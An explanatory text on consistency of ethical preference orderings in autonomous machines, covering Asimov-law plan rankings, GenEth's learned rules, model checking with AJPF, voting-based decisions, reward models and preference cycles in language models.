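Filtering is closely related to pairwise comparison. Each filter keeps the top group on one criterion, so the actions that survive every filter are the undominated ones in the corresponding priority ordering. The two methods differ when two plans tie at the top, because the best-plan rule then selects neither, while the filter keeps both. Since a filter never removes its top group, at least one action always remains.

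A tolerance can still make choices inconsistent when the criteria are applied as filters. Suppose the first filter keeps every plan within 0.5 m of the safest one for the person, and the second picks the shortest walk. From A, B and C, the first filter keeps B and C, and the second picks B. If C becomes unavailable, the first filter keeps A and B, and the second picks A. The robot therefore chooses B over A only when C is available, which violates Sen's property alpha. The cycle is also harder to notice, because the robot now always chooses a plan instead of stopping.

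The engine also differs in treating all humans as one type and adding up their outcomes. In the hole example, where a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, it would let two people have collisions (a total of 8) rather than let one fall. But it would let one person fall rather than let three have collisions (a total of 12). The priority ordering avoids trade-offs between humans and robots, but the choice of numbers still determines the trade-offs between people. Dennis and colleagues note that an individual can be a type of their own, which would avoid adding people's outcomes together but would require ranking one person above another.

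### From ranked principles to ranked plans

Some machines rank ethical principles instead of distances, and must then derive a ranking of plans from the ranking of principles. One example is ETHAN, an agent for unmanned aircraft. Dennis, Fisher and others introduced the approach in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* and developed it in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016).

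Dennis and Fisher (2024) explain in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that an ethical policy in this system consists of a finite set of principles and an order that shows how serious it is to violate each one. The order is total in the weak sense that any two principles are comparable but may be equally serious to violate. The agent favours plans that violate the fewest principles, "both in number and in gravity".

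In one example, an aircraft has to make an emergency landing. Harming people is the most serious violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. The aircraft can land in an empty field, in a field with power lines, on an empty road or in a field with people in it. The empty field is best because landing there violates nothing. The field with power lines and the road tie because landing on either puts property at risk, and the field with people is worst.

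These four plans raise no conflict between number and gravity, but others could. Suppose one landing would harm people and another would damage both the aircraft and some property. The first violates one principle and the second violates two less serious ones. If number came first, the aircraft would choose the landing that harms people.

Putting gravity first avoids this. We can count each plan's violations at every level of seriousness and compare the counts from the most serious level down. Written in the order people, animals, aircraft and property, the two plans become

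(1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).

The second plan is better on the first number, so it ranks higher. Every plan has one count at each level, so each level gives a strict weak order of the plans. Applying these orders by priority gives a strict weak order too. Two plans still tie if all their counts match, as with the power lines and the road.

A rule that required a plan to do at least as well on both number and gravity would be less useful, because it would leave the two landings tied, and such ties are not transitive. Suppose a third landing harmed animals and damaged property. The second would beat the third, since each violates two principles but harming animals is more serious than damaging the aircraft, yet the first would tie with both.

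*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) similarly sorts a robot's values, such as "do not harm humans" and "do not leave doors open", into priority levels. Without these levels, a plan that kept only the first value would count as equally good as a plan that kept only the second. The robot's own goals also have a level, which the paper calls the robot's degree of morality, because a robot whose goals rank lower gives more weight to its values.

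They offer two ways to compare plans within a level. One counts how many values each plan satisfies. The other prefers x to y only if x satisfies every value that y does and at least one more. This second method avoids treating different values as interchangeable, but leaves some plans unranked. For example, suppose values 1, 2 and 3 are on the top level and values 4 and 5 are below them:

| Plan | Top-level values satisfied | Lower-level values satisfied |
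|---|---|---|
| x | 1 and 2 | none |
| y | 3 | 4 |
| z | 1 | 4 and 5 |

At the top level, x ranks above z, but y is not comparable with either. If the robot treated y as tied with both and used the next level down to break the ties, it would rank z over y and y over x, completing a cycle.

Grandi and colleagues prevent this by going down a level only when two plans satisfy exactly the same values on the levels above. Plan y then remains unranked against x and z, so the relation is transitive but has no best plan. Counting the values satisfied on each level ranks all three plans. Plan x comes first because it satisfies two top-level values, while y and z satisfy one each, and z beats y on the lower level. But counting treats satisfying any two values on a level as better than satisfying any one of the others.

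## Checking the ordering by model checking

Theorems 1 to 3 concern the robot's comparison relations as its designers defined them on paper, but a program meant to implement them could still contain mistakes, such as consulting two criteria in the wrong order. Bremner and colleagues therefore examined the decision module with a model checker, a tool that tests whether a stated property holds in everything a program could do.

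### How model checking works

Louise Dennis gives a small example in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*. A robot has two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow the path if it believes there is a path. The property to check is that whenever the robot believes there is an obstacle, it tries to stop. Each belief can be present or absent, so there are four cases. If the path rule has priority, the property fails only when the robot believes there is both an obstacle and a path, because it then follows the path. A few test runs might miss this case, but a model checker covers all four.

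Bremner and colleagues used Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which extends a model checker for Java to programs built from beliefs and rules. Whenever the program needs information from outside, AJPF supplies one possible input and follows the program until it finishes or reaches a state that AJPF has already examined. AJPF then goes back and tries another input, until it has tried them all. This method can show that the robot chooses correctly given the information it has, but not that it always does the right thing in an unpredictable world.

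### Comparison results in place of distances

A distance can take infinitely many values, so AJPF could not try them all. Bremner and colleagues had it supply the results of comparisons instead. For each pair of plans and each of the three distance measures with cutoffs, either plan could be preferred or the two could tie. For walking distance and waiting time, the designers assumed that no plans tie, which left two possible results. AJPF also tried both the case where the person is close to danger and the case where they are not, because the robot uses a different comparison relation in each.

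With two plans, each relation has 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 combinations of results. Three plans form three pairs, so there are 54³ = 157,464 combinations. The five plans in the rescue trial form ten pairs, which would give about 2 × 10¹⁷ combinations.

This method leaves out the code that turns distances into comparisons, so AJPF would not detect a cutoff applied in the wrong direction or a gap at the cutoff.

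### The four properties

Three of the properties come from Asimov's laws. Suppose the robot has chosen plan x, and y is another available plan. With the cutoffs taken into account, the properties are:

| Law | What must be true if the robot chooses x |
|---|---|
| First | y does not leave the person further from danger than x does. |
| Second | If y leaves the robot closer to its ordered objective, then x leaves the person further from danger. |
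| Third | If y leaves the robot further from danger, then x is better for the person or leaves the robot closer to its objective. |

The fourth, which Bremner and colleagues number (7), is that the robot eventually chooses one of the available plans.

A robot that never chose anything would satisfy all three laws in the table, because they apply only once it has chosen. Property (7) rules out such a robot, and it is the only one of the four properties that depends on the comparisons being consistent. If the robot chooses x, then x has passed its check against y, and the order of the clauses ensures that the pair satisfies the laws, regardless of any preferences involving other plans.

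A conditional property is vacuously true if its condition never arises. A similar problem appears in *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026), which sets out ethical constraints on software that uses people's financial data to monitor their mental health. An automated solver found the constraints consistent, but its example was a system that collected and used no data. The researchers therefore also confirmed that the constraints ruled out each specific violation they tested and allowed data collection when the system met every requirement.

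The robot's published formulas have a related flaw. Those for the three laws refer to a belief called "current_plan", but the program's rules add one called "current_task", so all three are vacuously true if read literally. The first-law formula also has its comparison reversed, and the third-law formula swaps the person's danger with the robot's. These are probably slips in the write-up, since the verbal descriptions are correct. But AJPF would have passed the formulas as printed, so a successful check is informative only if someone has confirmed that the formula means what its author intended.

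### Results with two and three plans

| Property | Two plans | Three plans, no constraints | Three plans, consistency assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First law | 43 seconds | stopped after a week | 64 hours 10 minutes |
| Second law | 48 seconds | stopped after a week | 72 hours 33 minutes |
| Third law | 52 seconds | stopped after a week | 76 hours 19 minutes |
| (7), some plan chosen | not reported | failed quickly | about 3 days |
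| States, for the three laws | 1,192 | not reported | 1,708,076 |

Every check that finished succeeded, except the check of property (7) without constraints. In that check, AJPF soon found a counterexample, a combination of results for which the robot never chooses a plan.

Bremner and colleagues attributed this failure to the environment, the part of the model that supplies the inputs. It generated every combination of results, including many that no set of real distances could produce. They replaced it with a constrained environment, assuming that the comparisons on each criterion are transitive and that the robot's two overall relations are transitive and antisymmetric. This made property (7) true and reduced the search enough for AJPF to finish checking the three laws.

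### Why transitive criteria were not enough

Of the 27 possible patterns for three plans on a single criterion, 19 are transitive, and only 13 of those also have transitive ties.

Combining the criteria by priority gives the following counts for one of the robot's relations:

| Patterns allowed on each distance measure | Patterns per measure | Combinations | Combinations that give a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
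| All | 27 | 157,464 | 39,366 (25%) |
| Transitive | 19 | 41,154 | 2,562 (6%) |
| Transitive, with transitive ties | 13 | 13,182 | 0 |

The last criterion has no ties, so it has eight possible patterns in the first row and six in the other rows, where it must also be transitive. Because this criterion has no ties, one plan in each pair is always preferred overall, so the robot fails to choose only when there is a cycle.

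Without constraints, a quarter of the combinations give a cycle, so it is not surprising that AJPF quickly found a counterexample. Requiring each criterion to be transitive removes most of the cycles but leaves 2,562. These include the pattern that plans A, B and C formed under the tolerance, where the person's danger ranked only C over A, and walking distance ranked A over B and B over C. Bremner and colleagues therefore also had to assume that the overall relation is transitive, which excludes all 2,562.

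They could instead have assumed that ties on each criterion are transitive. The overall relation would then have been transitive by Theorem 2, and AJPF would have had 13,182 combinations to consider instead of 38,592. The robot's real measures allow even fewer. If no two plans share a value, two plans tie on a distance measure only when both are good enough, so no plan can rank ahead of two tied ones. With the repaired cutoffs, that leaves ten patterns per measure and 6,000 combinations.

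Some recent designs do not need this kind of assumption. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) compares actions by counting how many ethical properties each violates, starting at the highest priority level. Every action has one number at each level, so with three actions only the 13 patterns can occur. If two actions still tie overall, the program reports that its ethical model does not settle the choice.

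### What the check establishes

Bremner and colleagues assumed that the overall relation was transitive and antisymmetric. The last criterion makes the relation total, which together with these assumptions guarantees that a best plan exists. The three-day check of property (7) therefore showed only that the program finds the best plan when one exists.

Bremner and colleagues considered it sufficient to check three plans because their planner adds three. In the rescue trial, however, the robot compared five options, the planner's three and two destinations from its controller. Mathematically, checking three is still enough, because for a relation like the robot's, if every set of three plans has a best plan, so does every larger set. But AJPF did not check that the program handles five plans correctly.

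AJPF also checked an automatic translation of the decision module rather than the Python code that ran on the robot. The translation worked only for programs written in a restricted style. For example, the body of a rule could not contain loops or "if" statements. For full assurance, Bremner and colleagues recommended developing a model checker that works directly on Python. AJPF can already check programs in some specialised languages directly. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that with one of these, GWENDOLEN, AJPF checks the same code that the robot will run.

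### Monitoring the assumptions

A proof that relies on assumptions about the environment holds only when those assumptions are true. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) demonstrated the danger with a cruise-control program in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. They wanted to verify that the car would always eventually either believe conditions were safe or brake. Without constraints, verification in AJPF took about 19 minutes and 949 states. When they assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe and never presses both pedals at once, it took under 5 minutes and 355 states.

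They then changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The property was now false in general, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from ever braking. AJPF still verified the property under the assumptions, which excluded such drivers. In a motorway simulator, accelerating in unsafe conditions did cause a crash.

Their remedy is a runtime monitor, a program that watches the running system and reports when an assumption fails. They generate the monitor and the constrained environment from the same specification, so the monitor checks exactly the assumptions used in the proof. Dennis lists possible responses to an alarm: recording it for later analysis, handing control to a human, or entering a fail-safe mode.

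Bremner and colleagues mention this method but support their own assumptions with informal proofs in their supplement. A monitor for the robot's ordering would be simple, because the program already compares every pair of plans. After each round, the monitor could check that every set of three plans forms one of the 13 patterns on each criterion. Five plans contain only ten such sets. This check would expose the gap at the cutoff even when the lower criteria do not complete a cycle. But a monitor can detect a failure only when it occurs, and by then a person may be walking towards danger. It is better to repair the definition and prove it consistent beforehand, and use the monitor to catch programming errors.

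Runtime monitors can also reveal problems that a simulation misses. In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers checked an existing robotic system for capturing space debris against 20 formal requirements. Monitors detected faults that the researchers had introduced deliberately, and tests on a physical version exposed limitations that had not appeared in simulation. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unsolved problem. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to separating checks made during development from those made during operation, because the resulting safety case cannot adapt when the system changes.

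### Correct programs with the wrong rules

Dennis and Fisher distinguish two kinds of property that one can verify in an ethical reasoner. Some concern whether the program correctly implements its ethical theory, and others concern whether the designers gave it the right rules. Software engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation. Luckcuck (2021) explains in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that verification establishes that a product meets its specification, while validation establishes that it serves its intended purpose.

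Dennis and Fisher place the 2019 proof in the first category. It showed that the robot followed its ordering of Asimov's laws, but not that the ordering matched the values of the people affected. Dennis and Fisher also summarise the result too strongly, as showing that the robot would violate the third law only if every other plan violated the first or second. The first rescue trial is a counterexample. The robot chose the earliest interception point, which brought it within its danger cutoff, although the middle point violated neither the first law nor the second. The property AJPF checked allows this choice because it only compares how close the plans bring the robot to danger, and the middle point would have brought it closer.

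Their example of a program with the wrong rules is a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. It followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers had assigned a value of −1 to the lights being on, because lights use electricity, and 10 to people being safe. People needed the lights to see their way out, so the evacuation would have used a bad consequence (the lights being on) as the means to a good one (people being safe), and the program ruled it out.

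The program had applied the principle correctly, so checking the implementation would not have revealed the problem. The model also looked simple enough that the home's users might well have approved it. Dennis and Fisher therefore recommend checking specific scenarios where the right answer is known. For example, the home should always evacuate if there is a fire. They did this for the emergency landing, using AJPF to check every combination of the four landing sites. They confirmed, for instance, that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable. This approach helps less with ethical dilemmas, where people disagree about the right answer.

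In *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, Dyoub and Lisi (2025) carried out both kinds of check on a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot uses the severity of the patient's illness and their mental condition to estimate the risk to them. It then accepts the refusal or tries again, either immediately or later. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the risk is high" can be true to any degree from 0 to 1.

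Dyoub and Lisi converted the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that shows which rules can trigger which others, and searched it for missing, contradictory, redundant and circular rules. Circular rules depend on one another in a loop. They are unrelated to cycles of preference, which cannot arise here because the robot chooses an action directly from the risk level without comparing plans.

The rules passed this check. But when Dyoub and Lisi compared them with a reference model meant to represent expert judgement, they found that the robot's decisions did not account for the long-term consequences of missing the medicine. They added these consequences and ran two test cases. In one, the truth degree of "try again later" had to be above 0.7 under the reference model, but it was only 0.64 under the robot's rules.

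## Comparisons learned from human judgements

Dyoub and Lisi wrote their care robot's rules first and then compared them with expert judgement. A designer can also start from the judgements. People say which plan in each pair is better, and a program finds a comparison relation that fits their answers. Whether that relation is consistent depends largely on what kind of rule the program can learn.

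### How GenEth learns a rule

Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate their system, GenEth, with a car that has to decide whether to take over from its driver. Each plan gets a whole-number score for each duty, positive if the plan satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. An ethicist says which plan is better, and GenEth subtracts the worse plan's scores from the better plan's.

In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane, so the car should not take control. Leaving the driver alone scores 1 on respect for the driver's autonomy and taking control scores −1, so the better plan leads by 2. The plans score the same on preventing collisions and staying in lane.

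GenEth looks for a rule that accepts this case and rejects its reverse, in which the first plan is 2 worse on autonomy. It starts with a rule that accepts every pair and raises the minimum difference on each duty until the rule rejects the reversed case. A minimum of −1 on autonomy is enough, so the first rule it learns prefers x to y if x is at most 1 worse on autonomy.

In the second case, the driver keeps drifting out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car should take control. Taking control is 2 better on staying in lane and 2 worse on autonomy, so the first rule ranks the two plans in the wrong order. GenEth tightens the existing clause and adds another. The new rule prefers x to y if x is at most 1 worse on both staying in lane and autonomy, or at least 1 better on staying in lane.

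The method is called inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that finds logical rules to fit positive and negative examples. Anderson and Anderson chose it because ethicists can supply only a few examples and because people can read the rules it produces. A machine can also justify a decision by citing the clause of the rule that led to it and the cases from which that clause was learned.

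After six cases, the rule had five clauses. It prefers x to y if x is

1. at least 1 better on staying in lane,
2. at least 1 better on preventing collisions,
3. at least 1 better on preventing harm to people,
4. at least 1 better on keeping to the speed limit and at most 1 worse on preventing harm, or
5. at most 1 worse on each of staying in lane, autonomy, speed and preventing harm.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's rules from four domains by putting 28 questions to five ethicists, who agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers (88%). The project's own ethicist, one of the five, agreed every time, and the other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers (85%). Sixty percent of the questions came from the training cases. Each dilemma offered only two plans, so the test could not show whether the comparisons were consistent across three or more.

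### Sorting with a learned rule

The Andersons also used a learned rule to run a NAO robot that looks after older people. The robot scores six plans on seven duties. In one situation shown by Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, four of the duties distinguished between the plans:

| Plan | Honour commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
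| Charge its battery | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient about medicine | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify an overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Look for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The robot gave the reminder. No plan is best on every duty, so the choice depends on the rule, which has to give consistent answers for 15 pairs.

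*GENETH*, an earlier paper by Anderson and Anderson, says that a program can use a learned rule to sort plans because the relation is transitive. It describes the result as groups ordered by ethical preference, with the plans in each group equally preferable. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) adds that the system may choose any plan from the top group. This describes a strict weak order, which the Andersons' published rules do not fit.

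Suppose three plans differ only on the driver's autonomy, where they score −1, 0 and 1. Clause 5 of the driving rule ranks −1 above 0 and 0 above 1, because each is only 1 worse than the next, but no clause ranks −1 above 1. The relation is therefore not transitive. Adding the missing preference would contradict the first training case, in which the ethicist preferred an autonomy score of 1 to −1.

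The rule is not antisymmetric either. It also ranks the plan scoring 0 above the plan scoring −1, so each is ranked above the other. The rule can be read more charitably as "at least as good as", with x strictly preferred to y only when the rule holds for x over y but not for y over x. The plans scoring −1 and 0 are then tied, as are those scoring 0 and 1, but 1 is strictly preferred to −1. Clause 5 acts as a tolerance, so ties are not transitive and the plans do not fall into ranked groups.

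Under this reading, the driving rule's strict preferences are at least transitive, and they cannot form a cycle. A strictly preferred plan is never worse on staying in lane, preventing collisions or preventing harm, so all the plans in a cycle would have to be equal on these duties. When harm is equal, a strictly preferred plan is never worse on speed either, so they would be equal on speed too. The plans could then differ only on autonomy, and each step of the cycle would have to improve it by at least 2, which is impossible because a cycle returns to its starting plan.

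A programmer has to build this reading into the sorting procedure. If a single pass applied the original rule to plans scoring 1, 0 and −1, in that order, the plan scoring 0 would replace the one scoring 1, and the plan scoring −1 would then replace the one scoring 0. The car would choose the plan that respects the driver least, although the three plans are otherwise equal.

The ties can also be ethically odd. Suppose swerving to avoid a pedestrian scores 4 higher than staying on course on preventing harm to people, but 1 lower on preventing collisions because the car would scrape a parked vehicle. Clause 3 makes swerving preferable and clause 2 makes staying on course preferable, so the two plans are tied. Dennis and Fisher say that GenEth's rules divide the possible differences into regions that each determine the preferred plan, but here the regions overlap. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge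 that a rule learned from so few cases is incomplete and expect more cases to refine it.

### The medication rule

A second rule tells a robot whether to notify an overseer when a patient refuses medicine. In the short version given by Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, it prefers x to y if x is

1. at least 1 better on avoiding harm,
2. at least 3 better on benefit to the patient, or
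3. at most 1 worse on avoiding harm, at most 3 worse on benefit and at most 1 worse on respecting autonomy.

Scores run from −1 to 1 for harm and autonomy and from −2 to 2 for benefit. Here even the strict preferences are not transitive. Take three plans that score the same on harm:

| Plan | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | −1 |
| y | −2 | 1 |
| z | 0 | −1 |

Plan x is strictly preferred to y because it is 4 better on benefit. Plan y is strictly preferred to z because it is 2 better on autonomy and only 2 worse on benefit. But x and z are tied, so strict preference is not transitive. They are tied because clause 3 allows either order, even though x brings more benefit than z and respects autonomy equally.

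The published ranges rule out a cycle of strict preferences, but a slightly wider range for autonomy would allow one. If autonomy could run from −2 to 2, three plans could score (2, −2), (−2, 2) and (0, 0) for benefit and autonomy. The first would beat the second on benefit, the second would beat the third on autonomy, and the third would beat the first on autonomy.

When two cases have the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth prompts the ethicist to add a duty or widen a range, which is how the benefit range in this example grew from ±1 to ±2. GenEth would relearn the rule after such a change and might arrive at different minimums. But it checks only that the rule accepts each case and rejects its reverse, and neither check involves three plans at once.

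The loose minimums come from the training cases. In the medication cases, the two plans' scores on a duty were either opposite, such as 1 and −1, or both 0, so no example had a difference of 1. Anderson and Anderson warn that, with a single duty, a rule learned from one such case would prefer a plan that is at most 1 worse than the alternative, and so would prefer a plan to one with an identical score. Adding pairs with equal scores as negative examples raises the minimum to "at least 1 better". Anderson and Anderson therefore call the rule's verdicts on new cases provisional.

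### A cycle without two-way preferences

Tightening the minimums removes two-way preferences but not necessarily cycles. Consider a rule of the same form that prefers x to y if x is at least 3 better on avoiding harm, or if x is at most 1 worse on avoiding harm and at least 1 better on autonomy. This rule never prefers two plans to each other. Four plans have these scores:

| Plan | Avoiding harm | Autonomy | Preferred to | Because it is |
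|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 3 | b | 1 worse on harm, 1 better on autonomy |
| b | 1 | 2 | c | 1 worse on harm, 1 better on autonomy |
| c | 2 | 1 | d | 1 worse on harm, 1 better on autonomy |
| d | 3 | 0 | a | 3 better on harm |

The preferences form a cycle, so every plan loses to another and none is undominated. Each of the first three comparisons favours a plan with slightly less safety and slightly more autonomy, but the fourth favours the first plan over the last, which reverses all three trades at once. People's choices between Tversky's gambles formed a similar cycle.

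Checking sets of three would not reveal this cycle. Plans a and c are tied, as are b and d, so every set of three includes a tied pair and cannot form a cycle. If a relation has no ties, a designer needs to check only sets of three, but learned rules of this kind usually have ties.

Learning a score for each plan would avoid all these problems. Anderson and Anderson rejected fixed weights for the duties because they had proved earlier that such weights could not capture how duties interact. But fixed weights of 2 for staying in lane, 2 for preventing harm and 1 for each of the other three duties reproduce the verdicts in all six driving cases. They also favour swerving to save the pedestrian.

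Any other formula that scores each plan on its own would also avoid cycles. GenEth's rules can produce cycles because they apply thresholds to the differences between plans.

### Majority cycles

GenEth relies on agreement, and the Andersons think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists genuinely disagree. If a designer lets a majority decide instead, inconsistency can arise even when each person is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three plans:

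| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | x | y | z |
| Voter 2 | y | z | x |
| Voter 3 | z | x | y |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer x to y, voters 1 and 2 prefer y to z, and voters 2 and 3 prefer z to x. These majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. The cycle has the same structure as the earlier comparison of plans by a majority of hazards, with people in place of hazards.

Three voters can rank three plans in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, and 12 of these produce such a cycle. If all rankings were equally likely, a cycle would occur about 5.6% of the time. People's moral views are not random, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

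### Voting on a car's choices

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built a system that uses public opinion to choose between the possible outcomes of an unavoidable car accident. It is meant only for cases where there is no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law does not settle it.

The data came from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors to choose between two accidents. The accidents differ in features such as the number, age and sex of the victims and whether they are humans or animals. The researchers used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, an average of 14 each.

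The system first collects the comparisons, then learns a model of each person's preferences over all possible accidents, including ones nobody has compared. It then combines these models into one that represents society as a whole. When a car faces a particular set of options, the system uses the combined model to predict how people would rank them and applies a voting rule.

The combined model is where majority cycles disappear. Noothigattu and colleagues used a Thurstone–Mosteller model, which gives each option x a typical utility μ(x). A person's utility for x is this number plus random variation, which follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1/2 for every option. The probability that a randomly chosen person prefers x to y is then

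P(x over y) = Φ(μ(x) − μ(y)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. This exceeds 1/2 exactly when μ(x) is greater than μ(y). A majority therefore always prefers the option with the higher typical utility, and since each option has only one, the majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

Random utilities alone would not guarantee this. The routes 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7 also had random travel times, and they formed a cycle because the distributions of those times had different shapes. In the Thurstone–Mosteller model, all the distributions have the same shape and differ only in where they are centred.

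Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under this model. An option with the highest μ wins or ties for first under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike, and never penalises an option for rising in people's rankings. Common rules such as plurality (most first places) and Borda count (points for each position) meet these conditions. The car can therefore choose the option with the highest μ without running a vote.

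The proof relies on the fact that, if μ(x) is greater than μ(y), any ranking with x above y is at least as likely as the same ranking with the two swapped. Real voters' rankings need not fit this pattern. If equal numbers of people held the three rankings in the table above, two-thirds would prefer x to y, two-thirds y to z, and two-thirds z to x. The best-fitting values of μ would all be equal, so the model would predict an even split on every pair. The system avoids the cycle because its model of public opinion omits it, so a designer would have to check the original comparisons to find out whether there was one.

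### When voting rules agree

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (Fioravanti, Rahwan and Tohmé, 2022) extended this work by examining two ways one option can be better than another for a group. Under majority dominance, x dominates y if at least as many people prefer x to y as prefer y to x. This relation covers every pair but can form a cycle. Under position dominance, x dominates y if at least as many people rank x first as rank y first, at least as many rank x in the top two, and so on down the list. This relation is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked.

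The two can disagree even when there is no cycle. In an example that Fioravanti and colleagues take from earlier work, 11 equal groups of voters rank three options:

| Ranking | Groups |
|---|---|
| x, y, z | 4 |
| y, x, z | 2 |
| y, z, x | 3 |
| z, x, y | 2 |

Six of the 11 groups prefer x to y, and six prefer x to z, so x is best by majority. But y is best by position, because five groups rank it first and nine rank it in the top two, compared with four and eight for x.

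Fioravanti and colleagues showed that this disagreement also disappears when the model gives each option a single parameter. Their result covers a large family of distributions for the random utilities, including the normal, Poisson and gamma. Both kinds of dominance then rank the options by that parameter, and many voting rules that can otherwise give different results, including the Kemeny, Dodgson and Young rules, choose the same top options.

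They also proved that these rules are stable. If some of the options chosen from a menu are also on a smaller menu, the rule chooses exactly those options from the smaller one. Stability is equivalent to Sen's alpha and beta together, so one would expect it from a strict weak order.

Fioravanti and colleagues illustrate stability with a car that should make the same decision whether it carries three passengers or two. Their theorem does not cover this example, because changing the number of passengers changes the options instead of removing some of them. The theorem also takes the model as given. The agreement between voting rules, which a designer can cite as a reason for a decision, comes from assuming one parameter per option, whatever the voters think.

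### Reward models and general preference models

Developers of language models face the same choice of model. In a common training method, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to score answers to fit their choices. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model. If s(x) is the score of answer x, the probability that a person prefers x to y is

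P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(x) − s(y)))).

This has the same structure as the Thurstone–Mosteller formula, with a slightly different curve. The answer with the higher score is always the more likely choice, so the model cannot represent a cycle.

The model also constrains how strong the preferences are. The odds of preferring x to z must equal the odds of preferring x to y multiplied by the odds of preferring y to z. If 80% of people prefer x to y and 80% prefer y to z, the odds are 4 to 1 in both cases, so the model predicts odds of 16 to 1 for x over z, or about 94%. If the true figure is 70%, the preferences contain no cycle, but the model still cannot fit them exactly.

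Scores learned from human judgements do not measure how much better one answer is than another. Noothigattu and colleagues make this point about a system for allocating kidneys, which used weights learned from people's choices between types of patient. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, treating the young patient is not necessarily nine times as valuable to society.

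A general preference model takes both answers at once and predicts which one people will prefer, without first giving each a score. Zhang and colleagues describe a version in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) that represents answers as lists of numbers. In the simplest case, each answer is a point on a plane. If x is at (x₁, x₂) and y is at (y₁, y₂), the strength of the preference for x over y is

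x₁y₂ − x₂y₁.

Swapping the answers reverses the sign, so the model never ranks each of two answers above the other. But three points spaced evenly around a circle form a cycle. If the circle has a radius of 1, each preference has a strength of about 0.87. Replacing the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula with this strength gives a probability of about 70%.

Such a model can describe a group of people with a majority cycle more accurately than a reward model can. However, it does not identify a best answer to use as a training target, because a cycle has none. A reward model always ranks the answers, but it may discard some of people's real preferences to do so.

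### Measurements on language models

Language models can also make the comparisons themselves. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes from a set of 500 short descriptions and recorded which outcome each model chose. The researchers then sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the choices formed a cycle. The rate fell as models got larger and was below 1% for the largest, compared with 25% for random choices.

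This is good evidence that the larger models' choices were far from arbitrary, but a 1% rate of cycles still matters for a system that compares many plans. A menu of ten plans contains 120 sets of three, so at that rate it would contain 1.2 cycles on average, though many of them would lie below the best plan. Random sampling also tends to pick outcomes that differ greatly in value, whereas Tversky found cycles by choosing gambles that were close together. A similar search might find more cycles in language models. The study used models available by early 2025, so the rates for current ones may well differ.

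*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu et al., 2025) studies language models that judge other models' answers. AlpacaEval, a popular test, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of one fixed baseline model and ranks the models by how often they win. This assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, because the judge never compares the ranked models with one another. Xu and colleagues found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the ranking changed with the choice of baseline.

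They instead had every model compete against every other and fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the results. This brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers. Spearman's correlation between the two rankings rose from 95.0% to 96.4%, and Kendall's from 82.1% to 86.3%. The scores still cannot represent the judge's cycles, but the ranking no longer depends on a single baseline.

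## Cycling when a machine decides repeatedly

A cycle in a robot's ranking can leave it with no best plan in a single choice. When the robot chooses repeatedly, a cycle can also lead it from plan to plan and back to the first, with a loss at each switch. Philosophers call the financial version of this problem the *money pump*.

### The money pump

Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, describe a Mr. S., whose department head offers him a job as a full professor at $5,000, an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers full to associate and associate to assistant, because each time the higher rank outweighs a $500 difference in salary. But he prefers assistant to full, because a $1,000 difference outweighs the difference in rank.

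Suppose Mr. S. starts with the assistant professorship. For $25, the department head lets him have the associate professorship instead, and for another $25 the full professorship. But Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor than a full one, so the head offers him that trade for $25 too. If Mr. S. pays a third time, he has the job he started with and $75 less. The fee has to be small enough not to reverse any of his preferences.

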